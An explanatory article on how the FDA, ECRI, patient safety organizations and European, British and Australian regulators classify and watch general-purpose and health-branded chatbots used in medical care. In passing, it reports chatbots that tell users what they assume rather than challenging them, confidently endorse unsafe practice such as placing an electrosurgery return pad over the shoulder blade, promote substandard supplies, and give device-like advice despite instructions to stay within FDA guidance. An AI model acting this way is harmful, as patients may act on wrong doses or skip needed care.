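# How patient-safety bodies and device regulators handle general-purpose chatbots used in medical care

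## Chatbots in medical care and the bodies that watch for hazards

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, are conversational products that run on large language models and that companies sell for any use, not specifically for medicine. Patients ask them about symptoms and test results, doctors and nurses ask about treatments, and hospital staff ask about equipment and supplies. Their makers do not offer them as medical devices, so national rules for detecting dangerous devices mostly do not apply to them. Some bodies still watch for the dangers, including national regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), confidential reporting bodies called patient safety organizations, and ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical equipment. ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

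### How a chatbot produces a fluent wrong answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. Its makers then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful. To answer a question, the program predicts one piece, adds it to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that a sentence is true. A false sentence about a drug dose can have the same grammar and clinical vocabulary as a true one, so a reader who does not already know the dose cannot tell from the wording which is correct. Blum, in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, reported a similar explanation from ECRI's staff, who added that makers design chatbots to keep users engaged, so the chatbots tend not to challenge mistaken assumptions in a question. Someone who asks how to treat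 a condition they do not have may simply be given a treatment.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, which announced the 2026 list, goes further and says that companies program chatbots to sound confident and always give an answer. That is too strong for current models, because the tone comes from training and makers can change it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its free model had become better at explaining uncertainty and asking for missing context. The company made these measurements itself, but they are reason enough to treat confidently stated errors as a property of a particular model at a particular date.

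### Three kinds of product

Unlike a general-purpose chatbot, a health-branded chatbot is one that its maker offers specifically for health questions or to clinicians. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) announced one, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and wellness apps. Other examples are OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions with citations, and ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for care organizations. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) announced the addition of agents that can operate a computer. Health branding does not determine whether a chatbot is legally a medical device, and OpenAI says that it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment.

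Before software is cleared as a medical device, its maker tells a regulator what medical purpose it serves and submits evidence for that purpose, and the regulator then allows it onto the market. A typical example is a program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. Strictly, "cleared" is the FDA's word for its most common route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but people also use it loosely for the other routes.

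ChatGPT is now both a general-purpose chatbot and a health-branded product. Among people with early access to ChatGPT Health, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. OpenAI responded by letting adult users in the United States, from July 23, allow ChatGPT to draw on their connected records in any conversation (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A request for a restaurant can now take a dietary restriction into account. At that launch, users on the free plan had GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could get the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety body that receives a complaint about "ChatGPT" therefore has to find out which version of the product the complaint concerns.

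### Who uses chatbots in care, and for what

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, which reports that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions. In July, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. The weekly figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, so it grew by about 30% in half a year. The July announcement doesn't include a daily figure, but if daily use grew at the same rate, it would have passed 50 million people.

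These numbers come from the company that sells the product, and they cover topics as different as exercise routines and chest pain. They are also easy to mix up. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports another "more than 40 million" from OpenAI, but this figure counts messages, not people. US users sent that many each week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else.

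Independent polls give a better idea of how common the habit is, at least in the United States. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a large survey by the pollster Gallup. KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy, polled adults in late winter (KFF, 2026) and ran a second poll in May (KFF, 2026). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) of the Pew Research Center reported on a June survey in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

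| Poll | Dates | US adults | Who is behind it | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health | Oct. 27–Dec. 22, 2025 | 5,660 | West Health (money from the philanthropists Gary and Mary West), with Gallup | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | Feb. 24–Mar. 2, 2026 | 1,343 | KFF | Has done so in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 7–31, 2026 | 2,480 | KFF | Does so at least monthly | 29% |
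| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | Pew Research Center (main funder: The Pew Charitable Trusts) | Ever uses chatbots for any of eight health reasons | 34% |

The four shares do not show a trend because the questions differ. Only KFF's monthly question allows a comparison over time. The share was 17% in June 2024 and 29% in May 2026. OpenAI's own survey found a much higher share, three in five US adults in the past three months. OpenAI's figure is more doubtful because KFF found only about a third over a whole year.

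Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, whether or not the makers intend this use. Similar shares use them to understand lab results or a doctor's diagnosis, and 22% named low or no cost as a reason. The use that matters most for safety is deciding whether to see a doctor at all, which 15% do with a chatbot's help, because a wrong answer can keep someone at home who should be in an emergency room. In KFF's winter poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

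Some users go without care because of what they read. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, West Health reports that 14% skipped a provider visit they would otherwise have made. West Health projects this to roughly 14 million Americans, which seems inconsistent with its estimate that about 66 million have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The percentage is safer to cite, though it does not show how many of the skipped visits mattered. In the same group, 11% said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, which counts only the bad advice that people noticed. Pew's finding that 95% of users call the information at least somewhat helpful has a similar weakness, because patients may well call a fluent but wrong answer helpful.

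The survey figures for doctors do not measure chatbot use directly. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, 81% of physicians reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice. The 1,692 respondents took part voluntarily between January 15 and February 2, according to The ASCO Post. *AMA*, a Fierce Healthcare news story on the survey, describes the 81% as physicians who currently use AI at work, which is a different claim. In either wording, the figure covers AI of every kind, including software that drafts visit notes. The closest figure to chatbot use is the 39% of physicians who use AI to summarize research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from the previous survey.

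For other staff, OpenAI repeats figures from Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells reference products to clinicians. According to these figures, 53% of medical librarians, 46% of nurses, 43% of administrators and 41% of pharmacists use generative AI at work weekly, but only 26% of allied health workers such as paramedics and dietitians do. OpenAI gives no sample size. The sources describe chatbot use for equipment and supplies but give no figures for it. In the webcast that Blum covered, ECRI's experts said that hospital staff may use chatbots to make purchasing decisions and to help write reports, and the organization says that chatbots have promoted substandard supplies. This use deserves more attention than it gets, because a bad purchase can affect everyone a hospital treats with the product, whereas a patient's question affects only that patient.

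### Hazard, harm and near miss

A hazard is a fault, design feature or way of using a product that could harm someone, whether or not it has. Harm is an injury or a worse outcome that a patient has suffered. Much of the disagreement over chatbots in medicine comes from people treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

ECRI asked a chatbot whether the return electrode used in electrosurgery could go over the patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot answered that this placement was appropriate. In electrosurgery, the surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, and the return electrode, a large adhesive pad on the skin, carries the current back out of the body. The pad makes poor contact over a bony spot such as the shoulder blade, so the current concentrates in a small patch of skin and may burn the patient.

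ECRI asked the question itself, so the answer is evidence of a hazard. If a nurse had asked the same question before an operation and a colleague had moved the pad in time, that would have been a near miss, an error that someone catches before it reaches or hurts a patient. If the pad had stayed and the skin had burned, that would have been harm, but an investigator would still have had to find out whether the pad was there because of the chatbot or because of haste or habit. An adverse-event report, which is a notice to a regulator or safety body that a product *may* have contributed to harm or to a malfunction, can arrive before anyone has worked this out. ECRI's announcement names neither the model nor the date of the test, so readers can't tell whether a model of late 2026 would make the same mistake.

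### What each watchdog can do

ECRI has been evaluating medical technology for about six decades and has laboratories in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. It tests products, collects reports of problems, investigates incidents and publishes warnings. In 2020 it took over the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works on medication errors. ECRI cannot force companies or hospitals to act on its warnings. Its influence depends on hospitals trusting its judgment when they buy and use equipment.

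Patient safety organizations exist because fear of lawsuits discourages people from recording their mistakes. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to a federally listed organization, and keeps those reports confidential and largely out of court. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run one of these organizations together. Participation is voluntary. An organization can look for patterns across many hospitals and publish general lessons, but outsiders cannot inspect the reports. Hospitals could therefore report a run of chatbot errors without the public or the chatbot's maker seeing the details.

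Regulators have powers that these bodies lack. The FDA can demand evidence before a device above the lowest levels of risk goes on sale. It requires makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and it places narrower reporting duties on hospitals. It can order a recall when a device is likely to cause death or serious harm, although makers carry out most recalls voluntarily. In Australia, most devices must be on the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) register before anyone may supply them, and the TGA can suspend or cancel an entry. In the European Union, which has no single equivalent of the FDA, private certifiers called notified bodies review all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, while each country's own authority follows up incidents and can take a device off the market. Britain similarly divides the work between approved bodies and its regulator, the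 Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

All these powers apply to medical devices. If a chatbot is not a device, its maker does not have to give the regulator evidence before launch or report answers that go wrong, and the regulator cannot use its device powers to recall the product. Whether the powers apply therefore depends on how the law classifies the chatbot, and that classification is based mainly on the purpose for which the maker offers it.

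A chatbot is hard to regulate even when it counts as a device. Premarket review, a regulator's examination of a device before anyone may sell it, works best when the device has a stated task and does not change afterwards. The stroke program has one task, and a reviewer can check it against scans with a known diagnosis. A chatbot will attempt an answer about almost any condition. OpenAI has argued that because the FDA tends to evaluate devices disease by disease, it could request data on every possible disease, which the company calls neither feasible nor necessary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter review, but it is right that providing all this data is not feasible, and the difficulty grows when the maker replaces the model every few months.

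That puts more weight on postmarket monitoring, the tracking of a device's performance and failures once it is in use. On November 18, 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI-enabled devices in real-world use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no participating hospitals. The contract concerns devices, so it seems to exclude chatbots that are not devices. ECRI accepts problem reports whether or not the product is a device. In August ECRI (2026) announced that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care, and Schabacker said that reports had begun to come in by November.

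## Deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device in the United States

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes, an instrument, machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The FDA has long applied this definition to software. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from it. Two of those exclusions matter for chatbots, one for some programs that advise health professionals and the other for programs for healthy living.

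To classify a chatbot, a lawyer considers each of its functions separately, asking first whether the maker intends a medical use, then whether an exclusion applies, and then whether the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against products of that kind. In principle, the FDA could regulate ChatGPT's explanations of potassium results without regulating its ability to write poems.

### How the FDA establishes intended use

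Section 801.4 of the federal device regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. In practice, this means the intent a reasonable person would infer from the evidence, whatever the company's executives privately had in mind. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that isn't on the label or in the advertising.

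Some companies and trade groups wanted the FDA to look only at promotional claims when deciding a product's intended use. The agency refused and gave its reasons in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021). If only claims counted, a seller could escape regulation by making none, or by printing a false one. The FDA pointed to shops that sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption", and to a website that sold the active ingredients of prescription drugs "for research only". Juries convicted the sellers in both cases. In another case, a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves denied that they were meant for medical procedures. The court ruled that the gloves were devices anyway, partly because the only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use.

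The Supreme Court has not settled whether the law requires a claim. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices agreed with the FDA that it does not, but the majority declined to decide the question.

Under the rule, the FDA will not treat a company as intending a new use for its device merely because the company knows that health care providers use it that way. This limit protects only devices that the FDA has already approved, cleared, authorized or exempted from review, and a footnote in the Federal Register notice confirms that it does not cover products with no lawful medical use. A general-purpose chatbot has no such authorization. The limit also does not mention use by patients, who make up many of the people who ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI therefore could not rely on this limit to exclude its own published figures on health questions as evidence of intended use.

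A company's knowledge that people use its chatbot for medical care doesn't necessarily make the chatbot a device. Under the rule, knowledge *may* show intent, and the FDA says that one piece of evidence can settle some cases while others need several. In the cases the agency cites, there was usually stronger evidence of intent in addition to knowledge. One seller, for example, offered balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot of a rock concert, where it was hard to imagine an innocent purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has many nonmedical uses, such as writing computer code and cover letters. Knowledge of medical use counts against the company that makes it, but probably wouldn't be enough without evidence from the company's claims or the product's design.

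Design can include a device's name, as in the FDA's example of "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. It can also include which functions the maker has locked. When the FDA reviews software, it may ignore a locked medical function, but the maker must get any necessary clearance before unlocking it. By analogy, a chatbot that reliably refuses to calculate drug doses gives the FDA less evidence of a medical purpose than one that calculates them on request.

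### The exemption for software that advises professionals

Clinical decision support software gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. In 2016, Congress exempted this software from device law if it meets all of four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets each condition.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system. An ordinary photo becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so a chatbot that assesses a phone picture of a mole fails here. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern and is not.
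2. The software displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. The FDA expects the other information to be about as well verified as a guideline. An answer that a chatbot draws from cited guidelines fits this much better than one it composes from everything it learned from the web.
3. The software supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. A list of options qualifies, even a ranked list. A specific diagnosis or a directive does not.
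4. The software lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software, what data it used and how well the software performed in studies. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data, though it accepts other ways of meeting the condition. Citations let a doctor check an individual answer, but they do not provide the other recommended information, and a maker can hardly validate a general-purpose model for every question a doctor might type. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a program is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

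Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition whatever its maker discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its output. The FDA bases this on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and says the bias increases when a situation requires urgent action.

Software that advises patients cannot use the exemption because the conditions refer to a "health care professional", which the FDA reads as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. The agency says that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The restriction makes sense, since the exemption depends on a reader who can check the software's reasoning.

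However, a product that fails the exemption is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, and the FDA's statement about patients concerns software that its maker intends for advising them. A company that openly offers a chatbot to doctors has declared a medical purpose, so it must meet all four conditions or face regulation. Rather perversely, a company whose general-purpose chatbot gives the same advice to laypeople need not meet any of them, as long as the FDA accepts that the product's purpose is not medical.

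### Wellness products and the changes of January 2026

The other exclusion covers software that its maker intends for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's own policy is more lenient, and the agency does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products even to find out whether they are devices. Makers of these products may promise help with matters such as weight, sleep, stress or fitness. They may also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits affect it, for example by saying that a balanced diet "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes.

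In the FDA's wellness guidance, "low risk" is mainly about physical danger. The FDA asks whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses something like a laser. Bad advice is not among its examples, so a chatbot would probably meet this requirement easily, but its purpose can still exclude it. A chatbot that coaches people to sleep better fits the policy, but one that suggests causes for chest pain does not. The FDA excludes products that give treatment guidance or prompt specific clinical action, and it checks a product's "functionality" for these as well as its labels and advertisements. It also excludes any product whose maker intends its output to be used for treatment decisions such as medication dosing.

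The FDA issued new versions of both guidance documents on January 6, 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency made changes this large without asking for public comment. Neither document discusses chatbots. Gonzalez and Newberger also noted that neither specifically mentions artificial intelligence, which is correct except that the decision support guidance names "AI/ML techniques" once, as an example of a method that a maker might describe.

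The main change to the wellness policy concerns wearable products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin, its maker has validated the values and nothing about the product suggests clinical use. The change to the decision support policy matters more for chatbots. A program that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list still fails the third condition, so the device rules cover it. But the FDA now says it will not enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. One of its examples of this enforcement discretion is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The discretion does not extend to software that predicts a heart attack or similar event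 within the next 24 hours.

Lawyers disagree about how significant these changes are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) sees a significant shift, and adds that on January 7 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The agency does not seem to have kept track of its own changes. It reissued the decision support guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions, but the corrected text still lists the withdrawn document among existing policies.

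Covington and Cooley are more accurate about chatbots. A company that sells a chatbot to doctors has more freedom to let it give a single answer. But the FDA did not change its position on advice to patients, who are the larger group of users. Both documents are nonbinding, so the agency could reverse its policy without a new law.

### One insulin question, three products

Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes injects long-acting insulin every evening, and her blood glucose has been high for three mornings. She asks a general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT Health, and UpDoc (a prescription app that the FDA cleared in December 2025 under the number K253281) how many units she should take tonight, and each replies with a dose.

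| Product | Where it leaves the test | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | At intended use. The maker does not offer it for adjusting insulin, so it is probably not a device. | An advertisement for this use, or a built-in insulin calculator |
| ChatGPT Health | At intended use, if the FDA accepts OpenAI's statement that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. This is less certain. | A feature that turns connected glucose readings into doses |
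| UpDoc | It does not leave. Its maker offers it for managing medication, so it is a device and needed clearance. | Removal of the dosing function and the medical claims, leaving perhaps a food diary |

Whether either chatbot is a device depends on its intended use, because no later step in the test would exempt it. The decision support exemption covers only software for health professionals, and the woman is a patient. A product that its maker intends for dosing cannot be a wellness product. The FDA's list of devices includes software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from food, glucose and planned exercise.

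ChatGPT Health is the harder case because there is evidence on both sides. OpenAI put "Health" in the name and invites users to connect their medical records. But "Health" is much vaguer than "CardioCalm", and people can use their records to prepare for an appointment as well as to change a dose. OpenAI's position would be considerably stronger if ChatGPT Health reliably refused to answer dosing questions.

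The result can also depend on who asks. If the woman's doctor asked a chatbot that its maker offers to clinicians, such as OpenEvidence, the exemption could apply. A ranked list of adjustments with the relevant guidelines might qualify. A single dose would be a directive, and it would be hard to argue that no other dose was clinically appropriate. If the doctor had the chatbot analyze a week of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, it would also fail the first condition.

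UpDoc avoids these arguments because it does much less. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it is for adults with type 2 diabetes, and a health care provider sets up each patient's plan, which specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the software calculates the dose from the plan. UpDoc's maker advertises it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", but Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model only handles the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

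The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, the d-Nav System. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and providers could use the product safely. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, and it describes no separate test of what the model tells patients.

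The FDA also cleared a plan for future changes, which lets the company add languages, voice commands and new insulin products without another submission as long as the dosing remains deterministic. Letting the language model choose the dose would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new review. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* presents the clearance as proof of a viable route for medical software with a patient-facing language model. The clearance does show this for a conversational front end on a conventional calculator, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could get clearance for advice that the model generates itself.

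Like other device makers, UpDoc's maker must also report serious problems to the FDA.

### Device-like answers from unregulated models

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of advice the FDA regulates. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, the experiment simulated a clinician's use of the models. Both readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, most often in simulated emergencies. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), stresses that they did so despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidance.

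That version appeared in September 2024, so the models are at least two years old, and the result does not show how well a late-2026 model would follow the same instructions. The legal standard has also changed, so some single recommendations that counted as device-like in the experiment might now fall under the FDA's enforcement discretion, although advice in emergencies would not.

"Device-like" advice can also be correct. If someone collapses without a pulse, "start chest compressions now" is good advice, but it falls outside the exemption because it is a directive in an urgent situation. The experiment shows which legal category the advice resembled, not whether the advice would have harmed anyone.

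The title of the 2024 version uses the word "non-compliance", and its abstract describes the output as a violation of the FDA's requirements. The published abstract drops this language and says that the findings suggest a need for regulation if companies formally deploy such models for clinical use. The later wording is more accurate because the legal duty falls on a company that intends a medical use, and a model's answer does not break device law by itself. Given the findings, such a company still cannot assume that an instruction to the model will keep it within the exemption, if that is where it wants to stay.

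### Should output count as evidence of intended use?

If a chatbot readily gives the advice that a medical device would give, perhaps that advice should count as evidence of the chatbot's intended use. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, makes a similar argument about ChatGPT Health. OpenAI can expect people to use the product instead of paying a doctor to look at a lingering cough. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI releases it without guardrails against such use, medical advice is an intentional feature of the design, and the FDA may treat design as evidence of intent.

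The argument fits the FDA's refusal to let sellers define their products by disclaimer. It also fits how patients get hurt, because a chatbot's answer can lead a patient to take the wrong dose even if the patient never saw an advertisement for the chatbot.

One argument against treating a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device is that the user supplies the medical purpose. Such a chatbot will discuss insulin or tax law with anyone who asks. If each medical answer proved that the maker intended a medical use, every general-purpose chatbot would be a device, and a search engine that composes answers might be one too. Penn LDI also focuses on the maker's claims, saying that language models would likely meet the criteria for devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. This argument works well for a product that its maker promotes for no particular use, but less well for ChatGPT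 Health. OpenAI also weakened the argument for ordinary ChatGPT in July, when it began letting users bring their connected medical records into any conversation.

Disclaimers are a weaker defense. Courts treat them as evidence but ignore them when the circumstances contradict them. One court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent." The seller in that case was passing off imitation cocaine as incense, but OpenAI's disclaimer is at least partly true, since many people do use ChatGPT Health to understand a test result or prepare for an appointment. A court would probably give it more weight than the incense label, without treating it as decisive.

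Defenders of light regulation also argue that doctors should be free to choose their tools. The FDA generally does not interfere when a doctor uses a legally marketed product for an unapproved purpose, and Congress has written this principle into law for devices. But the principle covers only products that are already lawful for some medical use. It does not excuse a manufacturer from seeking clearance, and it does not apply to a patient who consults a chatbot alone.

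The concern about access to information is more serious. After the FDA proposed the current wording of section 801.4 in 2020, some commenters objected that the agency's approach to intended use threatened free speech. The agency replied in the Federal Register notice that courts allow speech as evidence of intent, and that evidence about a product's design will not typically involve speech. But evidence about a chatbot's design nearly always will, because the chatbot's output is text. The FDA's answer therefore does not settle whether the government may require permission for software that answers medical questions. A maker that could not get clearance for every possible question might block medical answers, which would most hurt people who turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a doctor.

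The best approach is to count a chatbot's output as evidence of its maker's intent, weighted by what the maker did to produce it. An answer that researchers coax out of a general-purpose model is weak evidence, but it is much stronger if the company trained the model on clinical conversations, tested it on dosing questions and then advertised the results. Section 801.4 already allows this weighing. Because the law looks at each function separately, the FDA could regulate insulin dosing without regulating everything else that a chatbot does. The agency has not committed itself to this or any other approach, and its August 2026 discussion paper leaves open which functions are devices.

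## How the European Union, Britain and Australia decide the same question

The European Union, Britain and Australia also classify software by the purpose its maker intends for it. The FDA can infer that purpose from nearly any relevant evidence, but European and British law rely mainly on what the maker writes and says about the product. That makes it easier for a general-purpose chatbot to stay outside device law. Australian law has similar wording, but the Australian regulator expects more of chatbot makers than European and British regulators do.

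### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating a disease. The manufacturer states this "intended purpose" in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Recital 19, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the regulation, says that "software for general purposes, even when used in a healthcare setting" is not a device. The recital dates from 2017, when the obvious examples were word processors and spreadsheets. A chatbot fits the description less well because it can suggest a diagnosis, but the wording still favors a company that sells its chatbot for any use.

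The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, publishes a step-by-step test for whether software counts as a device. The software must do more with data than store it, transmit it or run a simple search, it must do so for the benefit of individual patients, and it must have a medical purpose. A chatbot that composes an answer about one person's chest pain clearly passes the first step and probably the second, but a general-purpose chatbot fails the third. The consultancy OpenRegulatory writes in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) that whether software counts as a device depends almost entirely on what a company claims it does, not on how it works.

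The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) revised the test in June 2025. Sobande (2025), writing for a consultancy, found no substantive changes, though the new version mentions AI devices for the first time and stresses that each module of a product needs a clearly defined purpose. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025) is not legally binding, so regulators and courts can depart from it.

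Rulings of the EU's Court of Justice are binding, and the most important one for chatbots came in 2017, in a case brought by Snitem, a French trade association for device makers, and Philips. Philips sold hospitals a program that compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering, and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court ruled that software with this function was a medical device even though it never acted on the patient's body. It also ruled that software used in a medical setting is a device only if the manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose, and that one product can contain both modules that are medical devices and modules that are not.

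*Snitem* does not make ChatGPT a device, even when ChatGPT checks a patient's drug list for interactions as Philips's program did, because Philips offered its program for that task and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot does not. The ruling is more of a problem for health-branded chatbots, because a company cannot avoid device law by placing a medical function inside a larger product or by pointing out that the software only gives information to someone who then decides. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Data protection law may explain that exclusion just as well as device law does.

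Advertising can also bring a product under the rules. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Software under the medical devices regulations*, the EU's ban on misleading claims covers advertisements, and the MDCG interprets the ban as requiring clinical evidence for any claim about a medical purpose.

Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class of software that counts as a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Device software outside these descriptions is in Class I. Manufacturers normally declare their own compliance for Class I software, but a notified body has to certify software in any higher class. A chatbot that tells people whether their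 chest pain can wait until morning could therefore be in Class III, because a wrong answer may lead to death.

#### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the maker of a general-purpose model whether or not anyone has built a medical device on it. Since August 2025, makers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale damage to public health, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties give a European authority some information about chatbots that are not medical devices, but they don't require makers to show that a chatbot's medical answers are correct.

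Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. A chatbot can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The Act also lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, regardless of device law. If a hospital gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, the Act treats the hospital as the system's provider, with the duties the original maker would otherwise have.

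The European Commission proposed changes to both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation in late 2025. Its November proposal would postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for medical devices. Its December proposal would revise the Medical Device Regulation, let more low-risk software into Class I and remove most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices. The December proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and OpenRegulatory was still directing companies to the existing rules in August 2026. Neither proposal was meant to make general-purpose chatbots medical devices.

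### Britain

Britain's regulator, the MHRA, set out its position in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). A model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claims. It is likely to be one if someone develops, adapts or directs it for a medical purpose, or if its developer claims that it can serve such a purpose. The MHRA conceded that language models may struggle to meet device requirements, but said that this does not exempt them.

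In July 2026 the MHRA explained its reasoning in more detail in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. The guidance applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from an older EU law. Under these regulations, a product's labeling, instructions and promotional materials determine its intended purpose. The guidance covers only Great Britain because Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

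Some of the worked examples in the guidance apply easily to chatbots. A scribe that only summarizes a consultation is not a device, but the same scribe becomes one, with no change to its code, if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Another manufacturer says that its scribe gives no clinical suggestions, but the scribe is still a device because it has a medical function, a button for "generated insights" that proposes diagnoses.

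A chatbot that gives a diagnosis nobody advertised is a harder case, which neither example settles. The MHRA's position helps the makers of general-purpose models, because it says that "user misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". It also expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way they present the product, and to design products that keep to their stated purpose, although a general-purpose chatbot has no narrow stated purpose.

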